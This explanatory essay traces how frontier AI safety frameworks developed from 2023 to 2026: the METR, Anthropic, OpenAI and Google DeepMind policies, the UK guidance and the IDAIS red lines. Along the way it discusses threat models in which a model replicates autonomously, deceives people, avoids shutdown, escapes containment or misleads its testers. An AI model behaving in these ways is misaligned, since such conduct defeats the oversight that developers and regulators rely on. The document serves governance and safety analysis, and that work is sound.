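Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed attaching legal consequences to the same kind of test. They thought that frontier models posed an unusual problem for regulators because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. Seven of the paper's 24 authors had also worked on the Shevlane paper two months before.

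They regarded self-regulation as an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. They wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and enforce compliance. Governments might give a supervisory authority the power to impose penalties, or require a license to deploy a frontier model and possibly even to develop one.

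Under their draft standards, a risk assessment would have determined whether a developer could release a model without restrictions, only with safeguards, or not at all. Developers would have based the assessment on tests of dangerous capabilities and of how controllable the model was, let outside experts examine it, and repeated it if they learned something important after release.

This is stronger than a recommendation to respond appropriately, but it leaves open the hardest choice, which is where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The authors acknowledged this, and also that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for use in law. As a starting point, they suggested looking at models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, probably more than anyone had used by then. That number is easy to check, but it measures how much computation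 went into training, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. They also warned that regulation could be too heavy and stifle innovation, or too slow to keep up with the technology.

Holden Karnofsky gave feedback on the paper, according to its acknowledgments. He had therefore read at least some of these ideas a year before he published his own version in the 2024 Carnegie primer, though this doesn't show which of them, if any, he took from the paper.

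### OpenAI looks for a biological tripwire

The difficulty of setting a threshold became clearer when OpenAI tried to measure a single risk carefully. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports an experiment on whether GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), helped people find information about making biological weapons. The paper appeared after the first responsible scaling policies, but it mainly addressed a question that the 2023 papers had left open. Steven Adler, a co-author, had helped organize a February 2023 workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations that the Shevlane paper credits for useful discussions.

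OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists with access to GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

Every participant worked on five research tasks, one for each stage from forming an idea to releasing a pathogen. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, wrote the tasks and based each on a different process and biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

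Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' average scores rose by 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. The study found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The correction requires stronger evidence for each comparison, because the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look impressive by chance. A footnote adds that if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction and the difference would have been significant.

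Picking that measure afterward would not justify calling GPT-4 dangerous. The study also doesn't show that GPT-4 gave no help, because with 25 people in each group it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most and inconclusive. It added that the usual statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, although in a safety test, missing a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

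A bigger study would have helped, but everyone who takes part learns something about biological weapons, so OpenAI kept the number of participants low. It also had to pay for background checks, secure facilities and supervision. A developer could not easily repeat an experiment like this for every new model.

The controlled comparison was still an improvement on earlier testing. For the GPT-4 technical report, testers had put questions to both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. The later controlled study found no time savings. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks in the later study took only about 20 to 30 minutes each, but they show how much an apparent warning sign can depend on the questions testers choose.

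OpenAI wrote that it had aimed to create a "tripwire", a test that would show with reasonable confidence whether a model increased access to dangerous biological information. Unlike Bostrom's tripwire, which shut the machine down, OpenAI's would signal a need for caution and further testing if it went off.

OpenAI also did not know where to set the threshold. As a trial, it treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for greater concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences weren't statistically significant. OpenAI could not say whether an 8 was dangerous. Its researchers found step-by-step methods online more easily than they had expected, which suggested that the real obstacles for a would-be attacker were laboratory access and practical skill. If those became easier to get, the same score might be much more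 alarming. The study left open how developers could set tripwire thresholds in advance, and the question soon became more pressing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, the company later gave ChatGPT Agent that classification.

### If one model fails, who stops?

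Even if a perfect test led one developer to stop, less careful rivals might still build the same dangerous model a few months later. Shevlane and his coauthors feared that sharing the test results could make things worse, because competitors would realize they were behind and cut back on safety to catch up.

They sketched a compromise in which developers would promptly tell each other about serious alignment problems, but would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed certain thresholds. Setting those thresholds high would avoid revealing too much about ordinary progress. The sketch did not require the developers who received these reports to act on them.

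In September 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who had both commented on the Shevlane paper, proposed a fuller arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model failed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would pause some research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would then study the capability, take precautions and resume only once it was safe enough.

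With a shared pause, a failed test would affect every company in the group, so the company that found the problem would be penalized much less for finding it. But competitors would have to agree to hold back their products, which is the sort of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. A shared pause might protect the public, but companies could use a similar arrangement to slow down a faster rival or avoid the expense of competing. Alaga and Schuett recognized antitrust law as a serious obstacle. A government could remove it by ordering the pause itself, but only within its own borders. The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing frontier development. Scientific American observed that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them to.

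A developer can make a promise about its own models without its competitors' agreement. In the same month as Alaga and Schuett's proposal, METR asked companies to state in advance which test results would make it unsafe to continue, and whether they were prepared to pause if they saw those results.

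## What did the 2023 responsible scaling proposals ask developers to promise?

METR asked developers for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first one. Under METR's definition, a developer's RSP states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections. It also states the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models, or to keep making them more capable, until those protections improve. "Scaling" includes any increase in capability, so a company that gives an old model better tools is scaling it even without new training.

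The limit depends on current protections, so it can change. A company that improves its security enough may build a model that it would have had to hold back a year earlier. An RSP therefore gives the developer a reason to work on the protections first, without ruling out any capability forever.

### METR's five components

METR thought a good RSP should cover five things, and it offered sample wording for each.

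- Limits: which dangerous capabilities, if the developer observed them, would show that further scaling was unsafe or might well be.
- Protections: which parts of the developer's current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model goes past the limits and protections can't catch up quickly, and how cautiously it will treat the dangerous model it already has.
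- Accountability: how the developer makes sure it keeps its commitments, how outsiders can verify this and criticize the policy, and how the developer avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

METR did not choose the limits for developers, though it did work through some examples, which it described as best guesses.

One example was a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would have to prevent every user from getting such help and have security strong enough to stop malicious people from stealing the weights or getting around the restrictions in some other way. Even if it withheld the model, a developer without that security would have to protect the existing weights as well as it could and stop developing more models with such capabilities until its security improved.

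A developer that managed both could keep the model in use. METR thought this was worth allowing because the knowledge that helps someone make a bioweapon would probably come with knowledge that helps medical research.

The other main example was autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability METR had tested in GPT-4 and Claude. A hostile state or terrorist group could use a model with this ability as a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as by exploiting flaws in software. METR thought such a worm might grow to millions of copies and, with even a few human supporters, might be impractical to shut down. The main protection would be very good security against thieves, and possibly against the model itself. If a model gained the ability before this security was in place, the developer might confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

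METR thought adequate protections might require major advances in basic science if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to a model that could. An RSP might then commit the developer to pause indefinitely, a much larger promise than delaying a product until engineers finish a filter.

METR acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and hoped that companies' experience with RSPs would give regulators a tested starting point. A month later, METR edited the post because some readers feared it would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation.

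### The people behind the idea and what they hoped for

METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. It also acknowledged many unnamed people who had worked on similar ideas, so no one person should be considered the sole inventor.

Karnofsky has worked for a funder, a think tank and an AI developer. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile, he co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, where he wrote the 2024 primer. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its RSP.

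Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay on RSPs and pausing, that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader wondered how far those interests explained why he favored RSPs over an immediate pause. Another asked the following spring whether he was doing anything about the conflict, such as converting equity into cash. Karnofsky replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that his wife wasn't planning to divest the full amount. Readers should know about these substantial interests when weighing his case for conditional promises. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that if everyone shared his views on the risks, the world would adopt a global pause backed by regulation, and he presented RSPs as a compromise with people who did not share those views.

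In February 2026, while defending Anthropic's rewritten policy, Karnofsky gave three goals that he said the original proposal had been meant to serve.

1. RSPs would push companies to build protections urgently, because it would be embarrassing to fall short of a standard that they had publicly associated with safety.
2. They would be a testbed for practices that governments could later encourage or require.
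3. They would help people reach consensus and common knowledge about the risks of AI and how to reduce them.

He added that the first two goals did not require ironclad commitments, and that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

This recollection comes from someone with a policy change to justify, but documents from 2023 support much of it. METR had already argued in its post that RSPs would help developers decide which protections to work on first and would give the world "practice" for broader rules. In an essay that October, Karnofsky hoped that RSPs could produce wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause. But METR had also written that, given accurate enough tests, RSPs should halt AI development where dangerous capabilities appeared, so readers who took pausing to be central to the proposal had some basis for that reading.

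### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic wrote that its first policy was in the spirit of the framework Christiano and METR were developing, and thanked METR for substantial advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* notes that METR helped write the policy.

Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model with more dangerous capabilities belongs at a higher level, which requires stricter measures. "Containment" measures address the danger of merely possessing a model, since someone might steal it or it might escape. "Deployment" measures address the danger of using it, including use by Anthropic's own staff.

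| Level | Capabilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too weak or unreliable to add much risk | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Training to refuse harmful requests, rules for users, ways to report problems |
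| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Intensive attempts by experts to elicit dangerous help, automatic detection of misuse, monitoring of internal use, rapid repair of weaknesses |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

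Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 and saw a real risk that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3.

A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability or if further work could give it that ability for less than 1 percent of its original training cost. Whether the model refused dangerous requests therefore had almost no bearing on its level, because someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than that.

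Anthropic measured the added risk of misuse against what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks. A model might therefore drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defenses improved. But Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison. Otherwise, once one developer had released a dangerous model, every other developer could have argued that its own model added little risk.

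The policy was much more specific about autonomy than about misuse. Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts which kinds of help from a model would matter, and it acknowledged disagreement at every step, from choosing the threats to designing the tests. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks that it thought a competent human expert could each finish in roughly two to eight hours. One task required the model to write a worm that would spread a working AI agent across a few poorly secured test machines. Another was to add a control panel to an existing web application.

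Anthropic would give the model ten attempts at each task and count a single success as a pass. A model that passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five, would reach the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic chose this generous scoring because it thought developers could probably improve a model that succeeded one time in ten until it succeeded much more often. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of passing the task. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

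Anthropic's policy deliberately left ASL-4 undefined because the higher ASLs would have to cover models that nobody had built, whereas biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. Anthropic compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and write the tests for them before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model.

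Anthropic offered some early guesses about what would make a model ASL-4. The model might have become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks. It might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Or its weights might greatly help a malicious AI project. Protecting such a model could mean resisting a state that had the help of many employees and of the model itself, which Anthropic expected to require new research and several years of planning.

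Anthropic's caution about defining ASL-4 seems reasonable, since detailed rules for unfamiliar systems would probably have been wrong. But a conditional commitment is valuable partly because the developer makes it before knowing how burdensome it will be. Anthropic would write the ASL-4 rules when it was about to train an ASL-3 model, with competitors close by and a good idea of the burden strict rules would impose. It promised to write some definition by then, but didn't promise that the definition would be demanding.

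### How the safety buffer was supposed to work

A developer that tests only occasionally may find that its model crossed a dangerous threshold some time ago. To prevent this, Anthropic planned to design its tests to trigger somewhat below the capability level it was concerned about, and to run them often enough that a model could not go from below the trigger level to the level of concern between two tests. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning.

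Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new technique lets a developer get the same model with half the computation, a training run with that technique counts double. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning the capability it feared would require about six times as much effective compute as the capability that set off the test.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test should give a warning at 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before that point, at 16.6 units, finds nothing and continues training. The next test comes at four times that amount, or 66.4 units, and gives a warning while the model is still below 100.

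At that point, effective compute could grow by another factor of about 1.5 before the model became dangerous. Anthropic intended this margin to let training continue safely during testing, since a serious evaluation takes time.

In the worst case, then, the test catches the problem at two-thirds of the dangerous level. The scheme works only if the buffer is larger than the interval between tests. The table shows how it fails otherwise.

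| Situation | Test goes off at | Last test without a warning | Next test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold buffer | 16.7 units | 16.6 | 66.4 | Caught before 100 |
| Threefold buffer | 33.3 units | 33 | 132 | Caught too late |
| Sixfold buffer intended, but the testers miss some of the model's ability | 30 units | 29 | 116 | Caught too late |

The assumption in the last row matters most in practice. If testers underestimate a model, the alarm will go off later than planned. Once the real trigger rises above 25 units, a fourfold step can take a model past 100 without any warning.

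The calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities improve fairly smoothly as effective compute rises. If an ability appeared suddenly at 40 units, a test at 16.6 would find no sign of it. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but a model's ability to help with a pathogen might not improve at the same pace.

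A developer also has to estimate from a test score how much more compute would make a model dangerous. For autonomy, Anthropic set the threshold at half the tasks because that seemed conservative enough to provide the buffer, but the policy contains no calculation showing that a model at that threshold is a factor of six in compute away from danger. Even a correct threshold would not help if training used up the buffer before the evaluation finished.

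In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Some evaluations had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, which is the problem in the table's last row.

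The review found that Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Anthropic extended the regular interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed testing produced worse results. The argument about quality is fair, but a longer interval also leaves more time for new tools and techniques to make a model more capable before it is tested again.

### What Anthropic would do if a test went off

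If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would make sure they were active and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and study the model more closely, which could lead to several outcomes.

Anthropic might conclude that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to the next level. It would then write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close, training would stay on hold until Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its senior leaders would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

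If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had indicated, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses created a safety emergency. It did not expect to have to withdraw models often, because the buffer should leave some room for error.

These steps are definite, but Anthropic itself would decide whether an alarm had been false. It could change the policy only with its board's approval and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy. Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 mentioned external audits to support verification, but the first policy did not require them at ASL-3.

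Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that needs next quarter's model to pay its bills would find it hard to delay that model. Anthropic allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. METR had also suggested wording for an exception, for developers whose rivals pressed ahead.

### OpenAI scores each model twice

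In December 2023 OpenAI published its own version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category, a model's risk could be low, medium, high or critical.

For biological and similar weapons, a low-risk model is about as useful as a search engine or textbook. A medium-risk model gives existing experts meaningful help with a known threat. A high-risk model gives such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A critical-risk model can help even people with no training, enable an expert to create something new and highly dangerous, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

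OpenAI planned to score each model before and after mitigations, and the scores would determine what the company could do. For the first score, it would test versions without safeguards, including some it had specially trained for the misuse in question. For the second, it would repeat the tests with the safeguards in place.

- OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was medium or lower.
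- It could develop a model further only if its risk after mitigation was high or lower, with an exception for work that made the model safer.
- If the risk before mitigation was high or critical, it had to strengthen security against theft.

If a model could guide someone with a single biology course through making a known biological weapon, OpenAI would have rated its risk as high before mitigation, and Anthropic would very probably have treated it as ASL-3. Neither company could have released it without effective safeguards. But Anthropic had committed to having its stricter security in place before it trained such a model, and to pausing if it did not. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security by the time a model reached the high level, but its explicit rule against further development applied only to critical risk. Under that rule, OpenAI could have kept developing the model internally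 as long as the risk after mitigation stayed below critical.

OpenAI's framework was stricter, however, about how often to test. It promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase. By the arithmetic above, testing at each doubling requires a buffer only slightly larger than a factor of two, although OpenAI did not commit to a specific buffer size.

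OpenAI also let forecasts trigger a response. In one of its examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops developing the model until it has mitigations that will keep the risk at "high" or below. Anthropic also planned to make forecasts before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board.

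At OpenAI, a Preparedness team would test models and report every month, and a Safety Advisory Group would recommend what to do. The chief executive or a delegate would decide, without the group's participation if necessary, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its scores, but the advisory group, the leadership or the board would decide when to hold them.

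OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and published only an illustrative scorecard, with the letter X where percentages would go. One sample entry compared biologists using GPT and a search engine with biologists using a search engine alone. OpenAI's January 2024 experiment made much the same comparison with real participants.

The connection to METR is less direct than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI recognized other organizations for publishing RSPs and linked to METR's post, so it knew of the proposal. The Federation of American Scientists describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to METR's outline. Some influence is therefore likely, but OpenAI did not say which parts, if any, it had adopted.

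OpenAI also used the word "tripwires", by which it meant the smallest set of risk categories that would have to be involved in any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. The Carnegie Endowment's primer later used the word in a similar way, but for a specific ability rather than a whole category of risk.

### The British government's menu

The British government took up the idea before OpenAI published its framework. METR's September post mentioned a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who asked leading AI companies that month to publish their safety policies. According to the UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week.

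In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic made a commercial argument for its policy. The company said that its levels gave it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because each solution would unlock further scaling. If other companies adopted the same standard, competition might become a "race to the top". This argument fits the first of Karnofsky's goals, but it assumes that companies would rather meet a demanding standard than weaken it.

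On the same day as the press release, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good policies might contain. It lists nine processes, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Under that heading, developers would assess risks before and after building a model, set thresholds in advance, and commit to particular mitigations at each one. They would also prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were ready. This preparation might include warning customers that they could lose some access.

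Much of this resembles METR's outline, and the guide even recommends "buffer thresholds" that trigger action early. But the government gave public authorities a larger role. It suggested that a developer inform them when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment, after applying the mitigations and reassessing the remaining risk. It also recommended releasing models in small or reversible ways first, so that developers could notice harm before it became too large or impossible to undo. A service run on a company's own computers is reversible because the company can withdraw it, unlike weights that people have already downloaded.

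The government expressed its thresholds as levels of risk. A developer might decide, for instance, not to release a system that significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The developer would then have to translate that threshold into observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. The government doubted that any fixed set of tests could detect every risk reliably, so it suggested that developers also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

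The think tank IAPS later compared the guidance with Anthropic's policy in *Responsible Scaling*, which tentatively proposes putting numbers on the levels. It recommends setting the ASL-3 threshold at a risk one hundred times lower than the ASL-4 threshold, both measured before mitigation. In IAPS's example, an ASL-4 threshold of 1 in 10,000 would mean an ASL-3 threshold of 1 in a million. Numbers like these would make companies' policies much easier to compare, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event from a few test results.

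The British government said that its guide was not policy that companies had to enact, and that companies were best placed to decide which parts applied to them.

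## Where did the term "if-then commitment" come from?

The term "if-then commitment" comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio and other prominent scientists released on 24 October 2023, three days before the British government published its guide. They asked major AI companies to lay out if-then commitments, meaning that each company would state in advance which precautions it would take if particular "red-line capabilities" turned up in its models. They wanted these commitments to be detailed and independently scrutinized.

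The request took up two sentences of a paper in which, according to TIME, 24 authors called on governments to manage the risks of AI, especially extreme risks from the most advanced systems. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to require security that could withstand state hackers. The companies' promises were meant to cover the period before such rules existed.

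The definition was also looser than METR's proposal from a month earlier. It had an "if" and a "then", but no safety buffer, and it didn't mention delaying a model whose protections weren't ready. A company could have met the definition by promising to add a filter once a dangerous capability appeared.

### Tracing the credit

Holden Karnofsky credited the term to another paper in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The acknowledgements end with a note that the term "is due to this paper", with a link instead of a title. He almost certainly meant the Bengio paper, which had used the phrase in the same sense eleven months earlier. He credited it only for the name, since he traced his own part in the idea to his work with METR in 2023.

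It is harder to say whether the scientists took the idea from METR. They cited Shevlane and colleagues for "red-line capabilities", but that group's plan for testing models had let each developer decide how to respond. Even the later version of the scientists' paper cites neither METR's proposal nor Anthropic's policy. Several web pages in its references have an access date of 15 September 2023, four days before Anthropic's policy took effect. The scientists had therefore probably begun drafting before any company had such a policy in force, though they could have added the if-then passage late. Yoshua Bengio had worked on the Shevlane paper, as had Paul Christiano, who designed much of METR's proposal, so the two efforts were never entirely separate.

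### What changed in *Science*

*Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024, under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio and colleagues kept the definition of an if-then commitment and added a sentence after it asking regulators to draw on the best companies' commitments when writing standards for everyone. The commitments had been a stopgap in the October version, and the new sentence also made them a starting point for the rules that would replace them, which is close to what METR had hoped for.

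In *Science*, the authors also applied the conditional form to governments, calling for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. In October they had told governments to be ready to pause development in response to worrying capabilities, and now they wrote of halting both development and deployment.

Bengio and his coauthors also wanted developers of frontier models to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. Under a simple if-then commitment, a developer that tests its model and finds nothing can carry on, whereas a safety case also requires it to explain why finding nothing is good enough. Bengio and his coauthors thought current tests could too easily miss a problem for anyone to treat powerful new models as safe until proven unsafe. They wanted safety cases as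 part of regulation and if-then commitments from companies straight away.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) rejected even this temporary role for company promises. In *Taking control*, they argued that voluntary commitments would be an insufficient and inappropriate response to the risk of extinction. They wanted a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model. Bengio and his coauthors also considered voluntary promises insufficient, and they wrote in *Science* that existing government plans fell critically short. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether promises were worth having in the meantime.

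### Red lines in Beijing

In March 2024 some of the same scientists used "red line" in a stricter sense at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists and policy experts from China and the West. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed a statement after two days of talks in Beijing. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had all co-written the October paper, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

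IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits. No AI should:

- be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
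- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The list includes both abilities and behavior. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can copy itself, but a system crosses the line on power only when it acts, and by then a warning may be too late. The other four limits depend on the one on deception, because test results mean very little if a model can consistently fool its testers.

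In the October paper, a red-line capability would trigger safety measures, and the definition left room for the developer to continue once they were in place. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to cross their red lines at all, so those lines had no "then" setting out how a developer could continue. Their wording on weapons is somewhat flexible, since a developer could argue that a model with very reliable safeguards doesn't increase anyone's ability to design a weapon. That argument is harder to make about self-copying, where the limit applies to the ability itself.

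The signatories wanted governments to enforce the red lines. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. An international audit would check each country's rules against a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. No company's policy came close to these requirements. But the scientists could not impose any of them, and the statement left the methods for testing the red lines to be worked out later.

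The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the Beijing discussions as exploring "similar ideas" to if-then commitments, which on its own shows only a resemblance. The connection became explicit that September, when the group met in Venice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed early-warning thresholds below the red lines set in Beijing, and presented them as building on voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies. A model that reached one of these thresholds would face more rigorous checks, so a response could begin before anyone crossed a red line.

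### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* came out on 17 May 2024, three days before the *Science* paper. The company cited the British government's guide, METR's proposal and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it thanked METR for its expertise. Anca Dragan, who helped lead the work, was also an author of the *Science* paper, but she joined Google DeepMind after its manuscript was written. The framework doesn't use the term "if-then commitment".

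Google DeepMind calls a tripwire capability a "Critical Capability Level". To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm in some area, then identifies the minimum set of abilities the model would need to cause that harm. It began with seven levels.

| Area | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
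| Biosecurity, amateurs | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity, experts | Significantly help an expert develop a new threat that could cause a very severe incident |
| Cybersecurity, automation | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations |
| Cybersecurity, amateurs | Enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical infrastructure |
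| AI research, acceleration | Greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms |
| AI research, automation | Do all of the research at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

"Early warning evaluations" are the evaluation trigger. Google DeepMind aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design them to go off before a model came within a factor of six of a Critical Capability Level.

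The buffer was therefore the same size as the interval between tests, which left less margin than Anthropic's 2023 policy. In the earlier example, where a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, Google DeepMind could test it at 16.6 units, find nothing and not test again until 99.6. Anthropic would have to test again by 66.4. A test at 99.6 would still come before the model became dangerous, but it would leave almost no room to continue training during the evaluation.

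When a model set off a warning, the company would draw up a response plan. If the right mitigations weren't ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This wording didn't require a pause, though more testing is a sensible response to a warning that may be false.

The framework was vaguest about which mitigations a model would need. Google DeepMind described five levels of security for a model's weights, from ordinary industry practice to a setup in which people generally cannot access them, and four levels of protection for deployment. At the highest deployment level, the company would be very confident that nobody could reach the dangerous capability, though it acknowledged that achieving this was an open research problem. It did not match any of these levels to particular Critical Capability Levels, so a reader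 could not tell whether a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would get the second level of security or the fifth.

The Carnegie Endowment primer contrasted this with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which matched specific measures to specific capabilities. The title of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, is harsher. Google DeepMind had itself listed matching measures to capabilities as future work, and it planned to put the framework into effect only by early 2025.

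That February, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) filled part of the gap by recommending security levels for the Critical Capability Levels and introducing a more consistent procedure for choosing deployment mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also recommends security levels and sets out a procedure for choosing deployment mitigations. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, the company has to judge that its mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it prepares a safety case to inform that judgment. But it can wait to choose the specific mitigations until a model reaches that level, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need.

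Even the security recommendations are not fixed requirements. Google DeepMind can decide that weaker security is adequate, for example if it matches what others apply to similar models. It may also consider other companies' products when judging the risk of a release, and can conclude that its own model adds little danger if equally capable models are already public with few safeguards. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out this comparison.

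Version 3.1 also adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not critical. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raises the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

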